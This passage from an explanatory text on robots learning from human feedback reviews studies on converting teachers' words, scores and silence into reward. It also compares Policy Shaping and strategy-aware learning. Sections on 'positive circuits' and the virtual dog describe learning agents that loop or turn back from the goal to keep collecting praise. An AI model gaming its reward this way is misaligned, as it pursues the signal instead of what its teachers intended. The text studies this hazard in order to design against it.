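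Unlike Cliff's rule, VADER's rule for adverbs is additive. Hutto and Gilbert took 30 tweets, wrote variations of each and had 30 workers score them. Adding a word like "extremely" moved the score by 0.293 on average, and the program applies this as a fixed step, so "very good" becomes about 2.2. With the multiplier of 1.35 from the British averages, it would be about 2.6, and "very great" would be about 4.2, beyond the end of the scale. In the same experiment, writing a word in capitals raised intensity by 0.733, two and a half times as much as adding the adverb. Capitals are roughly the written equivalent of raising one's voice, which a plain transcript of a spoken lesson would leave out.

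### From the average word to one teacher's remark

Ratings like these can show which of two common words most people find more positive, and roughly how far apart the words are on the researchers' scale. They are better evidence than a designer's intuition, particularly for words of moderate strength.

The values also need updating, and more often for praise than for criticism. In *The Pollyanna Principle in English and French Lexis*, Armstrong and Hogg studied how young English and French speakers adopt new words of approval and disapproval. They cite an earlier observation that terms of approval go out of fashion quickly, as "smashing" did after the 1950s, while "blockhead", which a schoolboy wrote in a book in 1710, is still in use. They also note that "brilliant" has weakened in everyday speech to little more than "very good". Yet Americans who rated it on YouGov's list gave it 8.58,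 close to "excellent". Usage may differ between the countries, and people rating a word by itself may also think of its full dictionary meaning rather than how they would use it to praise a robot for parking well.

The value of a remark in a lesson depends on the teacher and the situation as well as on the word. Averaging over many respondents removes the differences between teachers, and presenting words without context removes the effect of the situation, but the designer wants to know about both.

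The survey also reverses the teacher's task, since respondents are given a word and choose a score, while a teacher sees an action and chooses a word. Suppose one teacher reserves "excellent" for the best tenth of the robot's moves and another says it after every correct one. Both might score the word at 9. A table built from their answers would then give the second teacher's robot as much reward for a routine correct turn as it gives the first teacher's robot for one of its best moves.

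## Experiments in which teachers give the numbers themselves

A designer can ask teachers to type a score instead of converting words like "excellent" into numbers for them. A teacher who keeps her highest praise for the best tenth of the robot's moves can then give those moves a 10 and ordinary ones a 6. But the designer still has to choose which score counts as zero reward, and whether a rise from 4 to 6 adds as much reward as a rise from 8 to 10. A score also needs to mean much the same thing throughout a lesson, and from one teacher to another if the robot has several.

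### The same clips, scored twice

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) compared scores with good/bad labels. They recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and showed them three-second clips of a humanoid robot trying to press a green button, with one arm movement per clip. Half the workers clicked "good" or "bad" after each clip, and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. The scale had no negative numbers, partly because a minus sign would have encouraged people to separate praise from criticism. Everyone had to respond to every clip, so nobody could use silence as a signal, which some teachers do deliberately.

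The 100 clips came from six attempts at the task, three of them successful. The researchers then played the whole series again without telling anyone. Three robotics specialists who tried the study beforehand didn't notice the repetition. Since the robot's behavior was identical in both halves, any change in the feedback came from the person giving it.

Workers repeated their good/bad label on 76.3 per cent of clips but their exact score on only 25.2 per cent. They came within one point of their earlier score on 58.2 per cent of clips and within two points on 77.7 per cent. The two-point figure is no longer significantly different from the label figure (p = 0.775). Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as labels if small mismatches don't count.

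This comparison favors scores, because allowing a two-point difference on an eleven-point scale also raises the agreement expected by chance. A worker who ignored the robot and picked numbers at random would also agree with herself more often under the looser rule, especially if she used only part of the scale.

| What counts as agreement | Observed average | Random choice from 0 to 10 | Random choice from 4 to 8 |
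|---|---|---|---|
| Same score | 25.2% | 9.1% | 20% |
| Within one point | 58.2% | 25.6% | 52% |
| Within two points | 77.7% | 40.5% | 76% |

The figures in the last column are uncomfortably close to the observed averages. Most workers used more of the scale than 4 to 8, so they were probably doing much better than chance, but we can't tell from the percentages alone. The figure for labels has the same weakness, because someone who clicked "good" at random 86 per cent of the time would give the same label both times on 76 per cent of clips.

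A two-point difference can also have a large effect on a learning algorithm. A worker who rates a clip 4 and later 6 counts as consistent under the looser rule, but if the designer treats 5 as zero, she has punished and then rewarded the same movement.

Workers differed from one another more clearly when they gave scores. After a correction for the large number of comparisons, the average worker in the good/bad group gave significantly different feedback from 58.1 per cent of the others, and the average worker in the score group from 84.4 per cent. The test compares the overall level of two workers' feedback, not their ratings of individual clips. If two workers ranked all the clips in the same order but one scored every clip two points higher, the test would probably find a difference. The figures therefore mostly reflect how generous people were. Eleven possible scores can also reveal differences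 in generosity that "good" and "bad" would hide, so the higher percentage in the score group doesn't necessarily mean that scoring makes people disagree more.

Yu and colleagues also compared the feedback with the quantities that three kinds of algorithm estimate from it. For TAMER they used Q-values, rescaled within each state. For COACH they used the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the agent's average result from that state. For policy shaping, which treats feedback as a judgment of whether an action is correct, they used the action's rank among those available. Scores and labels did not differ significantly in how well they correlated with any of the three quantities (p = 0.75 or higher).

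They measured this with rank correlation, which depends only on order, so the result supports using scores to rank actions but can't show that a 10 deserves twice the reward of a 5. They also tested the scores more directly by training one TAMER agent per worker. TAMER performs poorly without negative values, so they first subtracted 5 from every score, which made the zero point the designer's choice again. Agents trained on these scores earned on average about 0.9 less per run than agents trained on labels, in a task where the total could range from −50 to 14. STEADY, the researchers' own method for correcting each teacher's scores, did better than both. Scoring took hardly any longer than labelling (about 30 minutes in each group), but the extra detail didn't help the robot without a correction.

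### Partial credit in a card game

*When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a task in which sensible teachers could disagree more about what is good than they could when a robot presses a button. Thirty-six people scored a robot playing Set, a game in which players look for three matching cards. Cards vary in the number, shape, colour and fill of their symbols. Three cards form a set if each of these four features is either the same on all three cards or different on all three. Each board had 12 cards and exactly one set, so only one of the 220 possible selections of three cards was correct.

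A wrong selection can be nearly right because some of its cards belong to the solution or because some of its features meet the rules. Suppose the robot picks three cards with one, two and three symbols. Two are green and one is purple, two show squiggles and one an oval, and two are striped and one is outlined. Only the number of symbols meets the rules. But if two of these cards belong to the board's one correct set, the robot needs to change only one card. In the paper, c is the number of cards from the solution and f is the number of features that meet the rules, so this selection has c = 2 and f = 1.

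Each participant first tried the board for up to a minute and then saw the answer. The robot made its selections from a script, reaching the correct set after three or four failures. After each one the participant typed a score from 1 ("very poor") to 10 ("excellent"). Nobody told participants how to choose a score. They knew the robot wouldn't change during the session but believed their scores would help it learn later.

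Successes averaged 9.87. Failures averaged 4.20, with a standard deviation of 2.36, and everyone gave partial credit, meaning that they scored some failures higher than others. To find out what earned the credit, Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's scores:

score = β₀ + β_c c + β_f f

Only the weight on cards from the solution, β_c, differed significantly from zero for nine people. Only the weight on features, β_f, did for seven, and both weights did for 20. The participants' explanations in interviews fitted these results. The groups are approximate because each person gave only 34 scores, and with so few a small weight can easily fail to reach significance.

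Two people can score the same progress in opposite ways if they give credit for different things. On one board, the robot's successive failed attempts contained more cards from the solution but fewer features that met the rules. The table applies two invented formulas, one for each kind of credit, to those attempts.

| Robot's selection | c | f | Cards only: 1 + 3c | Features only: 1 + 2.25f | Average |
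|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7.75 | 4.4 |
| Second failure | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | 4.8 |
| Third failure | 2 | 1 | 7 | 3.25 | 5.1 |
| Success | 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A teacher who credits cards sees steady improvement, while a teacher who credits features sees steady decline. Both are consistent and neither is wrong, but they rank the failures in opposite orders, so stretching or shifting one teacher's scale can't make their scores agree. Averaging the scores removes nearly all the partial credit either teacher gave.

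If a designer used the scores directly as rewards and added them up, the positive scores for failure would favor a robot that failed before succeeding. With the average scores and no discounting, a robot that found the set at once would collect 9.87, while one that failed three times first would collect 22.47. Subtracting 5.5, the middle of the scale, makes the average failure worth −1.30 and puts the faster robot ahead. But a near miss that scored 7 would still be worth 1.5 every time the robot repeated it. Choosing where to put zero is therefore as much a problem for typed scores as for a table of words.

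Georgiou and colleagues avoided this by using the scores as labels for single selections, without adding them up. They used each person's formula to score selections on ten million computer-generated boards, each reduced to eight cards, and trained a separate neural network for each person to predict those scores from the cards alone. Each network played by choosing the selection with the highest predicted score. On 1,000 new boards, the 36 networks found the correct set 62.9 per cent of the time on average, with a range of 3.2 to 100 per cent. Guessing would succeed on 1.8 per cent of boards. The standard deviation was 41 percentage points, so most networks must have been either very good or very poor.

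The size of this gap is surprising because the robot's best choice is almost the same under every formula. The correct set has the most solution cards and the most valid features, so it gets the highest score under any formula that rewards at least one of these and penalises neither. A perfect learner would reach 100 per cent with any of them. The formulas differ in how easily a network can learn from them, just as an agent may find the same best policy sooner with one reward table than with another. Credit for features is probably easier to learn from because a network can work it out from the three selected cards alone, whereas credit for solution cards requires finding the set among the other cards on the board. How generously a teacher gives partial credit may also matter, because the networks learned by reducing squared errors, and widely spread scores give them larger differences to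 learn from.

Knowing the technology didn't reliably make people better teachers. Networks trained on the formulas of the 12 people who knew machine learning well or fairly well were not significantly more or less accurate than those trained on other people's formulas (p = 0.13). Familiarity with artificial intelligence and experience of playing Set also made no significant difference. However, with groups this small, the tests could have detected only large differences.

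The networks learned from formulas fitted to people's scores, not from the scores themselves. A formula with two weights gives the same score to the same kind of selection every time, which no participant is likely to have done, and it can't represent someone who gives hardly any credit until the robot is one card away. The formulas fit well, explaining 84 per cent of the variation in a person's scores on average. But more than half of the variation in the scores as a whole was the difference between success and failure, so the fit is weaker evidence about partial credit than it looks.

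Georgiou and colleagues also tried only one network design. A larger network, or one that compared each card with the others on the board, might have learned from the formulas on which this one failed. Because all the learning was simulated, participants never saw a robot fail to improve. If they had, they would probably have started scoring differently. The study is good evidence that consistent teachers can differ in ways that affect learning, but the range from 3.2 to 100 per cent is specific to this game and this network.

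### Scale use, credit and drift

These experiments involve three sources of variation that a designer could easily confuse. One is scale use, meaning how high a person scores and how widely she spreads her scores. Another is what earns credit, such as solution cards or valid features. The last is drift, a change in her scoring over time. A simple formula keeps them apart. If a teacher sees behaviour x at time t, her score might be

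s = a + b q(x) + d(t) + e

where q(x) is how good she thinks the behaviour is, a and b describe her use of the scale, d(t) is her drift so far, and e is whatever inconsistency remains.

The effect on learning depends on which part varies. A single teacher's a and b don't change the best policy in a continuing task where she scores every step. Either can change it when a robot learns from several people, and a can change it when episodes differ in length. A difference in q can change which behaviour scores highest, even in a one-step task. Drift makes the same action score higher or lower depending on when the robot did it.

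Differences in how people use a rating scale can be larger than the differences a designer wants to measure. *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports a test in which 21 people judged how human a robot's handwriting looked. Everyone scored the same 52 letters, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100. The best letter averaged 84 and the worst 57, a gap of 27 points. The most generous person gave an average score of 96 and the least generous 50, a gap of 46 points. A robot that learned from their pooled raw scores could get a higher reward for writing badly for a generous judge than for writing well for a strict one. These people were judging finished letters, not teaching, but there is no obvious reason why teaching would make their scoring more alike.

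People also differ in how finely they divide a scale when they can choose. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate short stretches of simulated robot movement and let them choose the number of categories. The participants used from 4 to 12 categories, and some put only one stretch in a category. A "4" could therefore be the top rating from one person and a low one from another. The researchers used only the order of each person's ratings and trained separate reward models for each person.

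Comparing exact agreement with rank correlation can help separate scale use from credit. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) includes a small study in which two of its authors watched clips of simulated robots and rated task completion and how natural the behaviour looked, each on a five-point scale. Some clips appeared twice without warning.

| Comparison | Question | Pairs of scores | Exact match | Rank correlation |
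|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, repeated clip | Completion | 19 | 84% | 0.91 |
| Same person, repeated clip | Naturalness | 16 | 62% | 0.71 |
| Two people, same clip | Completion | 24 | 42% | 0.83 |
| Two people, same clip | Naturalness | 17 | 53% | 0.54 |

For completion, the two raters gave the same score to fewer than half of the clips, but their scores put the clips in a similar order. This suggests that they saw the same successes but used the scale differently. For naturalness, their scores matched more often but agreed less about the order, so the raters seem to have had different ideas of what looks natural. The scores may have matched more often partly because the clips differed little in naturalness. Across the whole study, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoid robots were the lowest possible score. The numbers are rough because there were only two raters and few pairs,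 but they show that exact agreement can be a misleading measure of whether raters judge clips in the same way.

Another way to separate the two is to remove differences in scale use and see how much disagreement is left. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) did this with ratings of machine translations. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On a five-point scale, agreement between raters was 0.23. Subtracting each rater's average and dividing by the rater's standard deviation, which removes differences in a and b, raised it only to 0.28. Agreement between a rater's own scores for the same item was 0.40, so even individuals were far from consistent. Most of the disagreement came from different judgements or inconsistency, unlike in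 the handwriting study, where generosity varied widely. Correcting for scale use is easy and worthwhile, but a designer shouldn't expect it to make teachers interchangeable.

In *CHARM*, Fang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a teacher's background could predict her scores. They asked 46 people in a university building to score simulated robots assembling a nut or preparing coffee, on a scale from −2 to 2. A program given only a measure of the robot's performance, from a reward function derived from expert demonstrations, predicted the exact score 32.6 per cent of the time. Adding each person's answers to a questionnaire on matters such as personality, education and experience with robots raised this to 55.8 per cent. The questionnaire helped less in predicting whether a score was positive or negative, raising accuracy from 79.4 to 87.0 per cent. This suggests that people differed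 more in how strongly they scored than in whether they approved, although the easier question also left less room for improvement.

Fang and colleagues split their 4,655 scores at random, so the program usually trained on some of a person's scores and was tested on others from the same person. A full set of questionnaire answers is nearly enough to identify someone, so the program may have learned each individual's habits. The result shows that teachers have stable habits, which is useful for a robot that will hear from the same person again. It doesn't show that personality or education determines how people score, or that a robot could predict a stranger's scores from a questionnaire. Experience with robots had a correlation of 0.25 with accuracy, meaning how often a person's approval or disapproval matched the reward function, but with 46 people that falls short of the usual threshold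 for significance.

The repeated clips in the study by Yu and colleagues are the clearest evidence of drift, because the robot's behaviour stayed the same. In the second half, 74 of the 90 workers shifted their average feedback by more than 0.5 on the eleven-point scale, or their share of "good" labels by more than 5 percentage points. Chance explains some of this. If a worker randomly changed her label on 24 of the 100 clips, about the average number, her share of "good" labels would move by more than 5 points about three times in ten. But it moved that much for 33 of the 45 workers who gave labels, far more than chance would produce. A stricter test found significant changes for 15 workers who gave labels and 27 who gave scores. It treated the two halves as unrelated samples, although they contained the same clips, so it probably missed some real shifts.

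Of the workers whose scoring shifted, 48 became more generous and 26 became less generous. The experiment doesn't test Knox and Stone's conjecture that standards rise as an agent improves, because the robot never improved. Yu and colleagues suggest that people expected a robot to do well at such an easy task. Teachers drifted in both directions within half an hour, so a designer can't correct for drift by subtracting the same amount from everyone's later scores.

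Drift is harder to identify when the agent learns during the lesson. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) studied recordings of 50 people who had scored agents continuously while the agents learned to play three computer games. Ji and Chen plotted similar moments of play close together and coloured each by its score. Neighbouring moments often had very different scores, which they attribute to shifting expectations, as when a person first rewards exploration and later penalises it. But the plot doesn't show when each score was given, so the same pattern could come from careless scoring, or from details of the game that affected the person's scores but not the program's measure of similarity.

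Their training results support the idea of drift more directly. Ji and Chen converted scores into comparisons between pairs of moments, and agents did better when both moments came from the same five seconds than when they could come from anywhere in the session. This fits a standard that holds steady for a few seconds but shifts over several minutes. Nobody in these experiments taught the same robot for weeks, as the owner of a household robot would, so it is unclear whether a teacher's standard eventually settles or keeps shifting.

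## What teachers intend praise to tell the agent

Conversion tables, word ratings and typed scores usually treat a teacher's approval as an amount for the agent to collect. But a teacher who says "good" may only mean that the agent has just made the right move, or that it is doing better than before. She wouldn't expect it to repeat the move just to hear the word again. Several research groups have tested what people mean by their feedback, and some have based learning rules on the results.

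### More praise than criticism

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt with a reward of −1. Sophie learned by Q-learning with a discount factor γ of 0.75.

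The teachers dragged the mouse up or down to send a value between −1 and 1, and they could click on an object to show that the message was about it. They could not give commands. The program recorded the clicked object but treated the message as ordinary reward, so the researchers could compare what people were trying to communicate with what the algorithm could use.

All but one of the teachers succeeded. On average, 69.8 per cent of their rewards were positive. Most gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still making many mistakes, so its improvement alone doesn't explain the imbalance. Some said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues also suspected that people gave up on criticism because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. They proposed that it should undo its last action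 when criticised, for example by putting down what it had just picked up. According to *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), teachers in later work used the evaluation channel less for encouragement when they had a separate button for it.

Many people also used rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 sometimes rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. An empty bowl on a shelf is not something to praise, so they must have meant something like "pick that up". Q-learning cannot represent such a suggestion, and it credited the reward to the action Sophie had just taken.

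Teachers changed their habits as they understood the learner better. They averaged 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the lesson. Thomaz and colleagues attribute the rise to people realising that their feedback was working, even though the improvement showed only when Sophie started a new attempt. Many also stopped clicking on objects once they noticed it made no difference. An algorithm that treats rewards as a fixed property of the kitchen cannot account for either change.

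### Loops of positive reward

A bias towards praise is risky when an agent can return to where it has already been. Knox and Stone call a sequence of steps a "positive circuit" if the agent can repeat it indefinitely and receives more reward than punishment each time. The robot arm follows one when it steps back, receives no feedback, then steps forward and is told "excellent". Suppose a circuit earns an average of 0.5 per step and γ is 0.99. Following it forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or 50. An agent one step from the goal should therefore turn back unless the last step earns at least 50, a hundred times the circuit's average reward per step. If γ is 1, the circuit is worth an infinite amount, so no finite reward for finishing can match it.

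To see how common the bias was, Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car out of a valley. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris players gave more praise than criticism even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

They then ran six experiments. In one, they trained new agents on models of the rewards that 19 of these people had given for the driving task, using different discount factors (γ). When γ was 1, all 19 agents got the worst possible score because they failed to leave the valley before time ran out. When γ was 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet every agent collected more predicted reward with γ at 1 than at 0, so the agents that failed the task did better by the learning algorithm's standard.

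But the original teachers had trained agents that considered only immediate reward, and they might have taught differently if the agents had also taken future reward into account. Knox and Stone therefore asked people to train a robot live in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 steps. One key sent +1 and another sent −1, and people knew that pressing a key more often made the feedback stronger. Significantly more agents reached the goal five times when the discount factor γ was 0 than when it was 0.9 or 1.

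Most teachers adapted to a γ of 0.99 or 1 by giving more punishment than reward, and one teacher of a robot with γ at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. But 35 of the 42 reward models that people created still contained a positive circuit, including half of those from people who mostly punished. The teachers who avoided circuits had all given at least one and a half times as much punishment as reward, which is hard to do for someone who wants to encourage a robot.

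A designer could make every reward negative so that the agent tries to finish as soon as possible, but this works only if every ending is a success. If the agent can also end an episode by falling into a pit, and the pit is closer than the goal, it should choose the pit.

Knox and Stone found a better remedy, which was to make the task continuing instead of episodic. They still returned the robot to the start each time it reached the goal, but they let rewards from the next attempt count towards its earlier actions, so finishing no longer meant giving up future praise. In this version, agents did about equally well with every discount factor below 1, and those that were praised more no longer tended to do worse.

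Adding up rewards also had an advantage in the continuing version. After agents had learned the route, Knox and Stone blocked it near the goal. With γ at 0.99, 9 of 19 agents found another way there, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower values. In another test, 18 of the 19 agents with γ at 0.99 reached the goal from all ten cells that lay off the best route. These agents seem to have learned where the teacher wanted them to go as well as which steps she liked. An agent that considers only immediate reward needs her approval for each step of a new route.

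These results came from an agent that could update its estimates for all 30 cells about 40 times per step, which is impossible in a large task. Knox and Stone also tried a method that mostly updates cells near the agent. With it, the agent took 272 steps on average to first reach the goal, compared with 93 with the full method. They suspect that positive reward was again the cause. Every estimate starts at 0, so cells where the agent has received praise look better than cells it has never visited, and it stays near them. The remaining experiments, in a continuing version of the driving task and in a maze with a pit, gave broadly similar results. In the maze, the full method on the continuing task did best. For practical systems, Knox and Stone recommend using only immediate reward, and they leave adding up praise over long periods to research.

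### Comments on a dog's steps

People might create positive circuits because they don't think of praise as something to collect, or because they don't notice the loophole. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) tested what kind of learner people have in mind. Participants taught virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without walking on the garden. After each of the dog's moves, they set a slider that ranged from a mild electric shock to a few treats, with "Bad dog", doing nothing and "Good dog" in between.

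The researchers compared two kinds of learner. A reward-maximising dog chooses the action with the highest expected return, so its choice also depends on the feedback it expects for later steps. An action-feedback dog treats feedback as a judgement of the step it has just taken, and in each place it chooses the step with the best feedback. If a teacher praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one, the action-feedback dog learns the path. The reward-maximising dog may instead walk most of the way to the house, take a scolding for cutting back through the garden, and start again to collect more praise.

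In the first experiment, 39 people each judged 24 moves, each by a different dog. Ho and colleagues then added up the feedback for a six-step loop of this kind. With each step scored from −1 to 1, the loop's total averaged 1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people, so a reward-maximising dog would have had good reason to keep repeating the loop.

The teachers might still have assumed that dogs have no interest in later treats, in which case the loop wouldn't matter. But 92 per cent said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. If praise is worth 0.5 and a scolding −0.5, a reward-maximising dog has this preference when

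−1 − γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ > 0

which holds when γ is above about 0.79. So people expected dogs to look several steps ahead but still gave feedback that such a dog could exploit.

This fits the idea that people use praise to communicate, but it doesn't show that they all communicate the same thing. Ho and colleagues found two groups of 17 people who gave feedback differently. One group rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. The other rewarded dogs for being on the path even when they were walking away from the house, as if to say that dogs should stay on paths and out of gardens. This second group would have confused an action-feedback dog too, because it would interpret the rewards as meaning that both directions were right. Only one of the 39 people gave feedback that would suit a reward-maximiser.

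In a second experiment, 37 people each taught a single dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed a script in which it improved, and on the last day it walked the loop. The total for the loop was still positive on average, at 0.67, but only 24 of the 37 teachers gave a positive total. Teachers also reduced their rewards for correct steps as the dog improved, though not to zero. Ho and colleagues suggest that some teachers were trying to wean the dog off rewards.

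An obvious objection is that people had little chance to see the loop go wrong. A longer article, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), added experiments in which people taught real learning algorithms, some of which maximised reward. It reports that people were strongly biased towards using rewards and punishments to communicate across all the studies. *Punishment*, a related project, reports that people expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does, provided it carries a message.

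A designer can take a practical lesson from this without settling what teachers have in mind. Whether they are communicating or just overlooking the loop, an agent that collects their praise may learn the wrong behaviour. The 2019 article describes an alternative, which is to work out what the teacher wants from everything she has said so far. If π* is the policy she wants, the learner estimates

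P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π*) × …

where each f is her feedback on an action a in a state s. A remark makes a policy more plausible if a teacher who wanted that policy would probably have made it. Going round a loop a hundred times earns nothing extra, because praise is now evidence.

### Praise as a label

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, turned this idea into a simple rule. They treat each positive remark as a label meaning "right" and each negative one as "wrong". C is the probability that a label is correct, allowing for noise between what the teacher means and what the agent receives. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action in a given state minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is

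P = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

Suppose C is 0.8 and the teacher has praised a left turn at a junction three times and criticised it once, so Δ is 2. The formula gives a probability of 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Without any labels, Δ is 0 and the probability is 0.5.

| Net "right" labels (Δ) | C = 0.55 | C = 0.7 | C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 45% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 84% | 94% |
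| 3 | 65% | 93% | 98% |

Each "right" multiplies the odds that the action is right by C/(1 − C), where C is the assumed probability that a label is correct. When C is 0.8, the odds are multiplied by 4. "Good" and "marvellous" both count as one label, so the designer doesn't have to decide how far apart they are. The designer still has to choose C, however, and at 0.55 it takes 14 "right" labels to produce about as much confidence as two do at 0.8. A designer could estimate C by checking how often a teacher's labels are correct in a task with known answers, but there is no such check for whether "good" is worth 10.

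Policy Shaping assumes that the agent is also learning from the task's own reward. For each action, it multiplies the probability based on that experience by the probability based on the labels, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If experience gives a left turn a probability of 0.3 and a right turn 0.7, and the labels give them 0.94 and 0.06, the combined probability of turning left is about 87 per cent. The labels affect what the agent does but never enter its estimates of the task's reward, so praise cannot add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal.

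Griffith and colleagues compared their method with three others that convert feedback into a number, using small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They used a simulated teacher so that they could control how often it gave feedback and how often it was wrong. To be fair to the other methods, they tried values of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 for a positive label and kept the best. When they simply added feedback to the task's reward, the best value was 100 in Pac-Man and 1 in Frogger, even though winning was worth 500 points in both games. A value tuned in one game would therefore have been a bad choice in the other.

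With constant and perfect feedback, Policy Shaping clearly did best in both games. When the teacher commented half the time and was right 80 per cent of the time, Policy Shaping still did best in Frogger, but in Pac-Man a method that used feedback to bias the choice of action did better. The simulated teacher also behaved exactly as the formula assumes, which favors the formula. Its mistakes were independent of one another, whereas a person who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again. Repeated remarks about a single turn are not independent labels either.

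Cederborg and colleagues tested the method with 26 human teachers, who watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They set C to 0.7 and let agents learn for 1,000 games with each person's labels. They also used a simulated teacher that knew one winning strategy. The table gives the average scores on two boards.

| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
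|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the simulated teacher, which the researchers had not expected. The simulated teacher labelled any departure from its own strategy as wrong, even when the move would also have won, while people accepted several good strategies. This supports judging each action separately. The original Policy Shaping formula for combining labels assumes that the teacher has only one correct action in mind, so praise for a left turn counts against a right turn. Cederborg and colleagues dropped that assumption. Without it, the probability of turning left in the junction example would be 45 per cent instead of 87, because the labels would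 give the agent no reason to avoid turning right.

In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz later extended the method to tasks with too many states to keep a separate count for each. A neural network estimates from the labels whether an action is right, so feedback in one situation can help in similar ones. The feedback is still either positive or negative. According to *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), moving from treating criticism and praise as reward to treating them as information about the policy improved efficiency.

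### What silence means

People in the Pac-Man study were silent about 30 per cent of the time, and the table shows that instructions about silence changed how useful their feedback was. Those told that silence meant "no mistake" were also told to press the "correct" key only when they were sure an action was the best one. Their feedback helped the agent less, presumably because they praised fewer good moves. Each group had only 13 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

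An alternative to instructing teachers is to learn what their silence means. Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015), in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, describe a method called strategy-aware Bayesian learning, or SABL. It assumes that a teacher first decides whether an action was right and makes a mistake with probability ε. She then decides whether to speak. If she thinks the action was right, she withholds praise with probability μ⁺, and if she thinks it was wrong, she withholds criticism with probability μ⁻. After an action that really was right, the probabilities of the three possible responses are

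praise: (1 − ε)(1 − μ⁺)

criticism: ε(1 − μ⁻)

silence: (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

After a wrong action, the probability of silence is (1 − ε)μ⁻ + εμ⁺. The agent compares this with the probability of silence after a right action to infer which kind of action more likely led to the silence. The next table shows this comparison for four kinds of teacher, with ε = 0.1 and right and wrong actions equally likely beforehand.

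| Teacher's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Silence after a right action | Silence after a wrong action | Chance that the action was right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on almost everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Praises but rarely criticises | 0.1 | 0.9 | 18% | 82% | 18% |
| Criticises but rarely praises | 0.9 | 0.1 | 82% | 18% | 82% |
| Rarely comments | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 90% | 50% |

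The same silence can therefore be evidence for or against an action. A conversion table that gives silence a value of 0 discards this evidence, as does a program that skips every step without feedback. For example, the four teachers in Austermann's pilot study stayed silent after many good actions but after hardly any bad ones. If good and bad actions were equally common, silence alone from these teachers would make an action about 94 per cent likely to be good.

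The withholding probabilities, μ⁺ and μ⁻, don't affect the meaning of spoken feedback. Whatever their values, praise is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely after a right action as after a wrong one. Policy Shaping uses the same factor, with C equal to 1 − ε. An agent therefore learns the same thing from spoken feedback under either method, but strategy-aware learning also lets it learn when the teacher says nothing.

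A version called I-SABL can estimate the two probabilities during the lesson. In situations where the right action is already known, the agent can check how the teacher responded to it. A teacher who stayed silent after nine moves known to be right probably doesn't praise much, so her silence after an uncertain move shouldn't count heavily against that move. The algorithm considers a range of possible feedback habits and weights each by how well it fits her feedback.

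Peng and colleagues also asked 30 online workers to train a virtual dog to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The program used the workers' feedback to work out which task on a list they wanted, then planned the dog's route itself. This gives the agent some of the advantage Knox and Stone found in adding up rewards, because it can act sensibly in places where it has received no feedback. The dog learned the right behaviour in 90 per cent of the tasks.

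In about four out of five training runs, the workers were silent after at least half of the right moves and at least half of the wrong ones. They praised most of the right moves in only about one run in 20, whereas the teachers in Sophie's kitchen were generous with praise. Peng and colleagues point out that their dog often did the right thing without any feedback, which gave people little reason to praise it. A positive bias therefore seems to depend on the task and the learner, and a designer shouldn't assume it in every lesson. The most common habit, staying mostly silent, also makes strategy-aware learning harder, because silence carries little information when a teacher rarely comments.

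The method assumes that a teacher's habits stay the same throughout a session, but 26 of the 30 workers changed theirs at least once. Most of these changes were towards saying less. When people stopped criticising mistakes, it was usually after the dog had learned the command, and they seemed to be watching to see whether the command still worked. An agent that had learned that its teacher criticises every mistake would read silence as approval, which would be correct only while she was still teaching.

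### Praise compared with what the agent usually does

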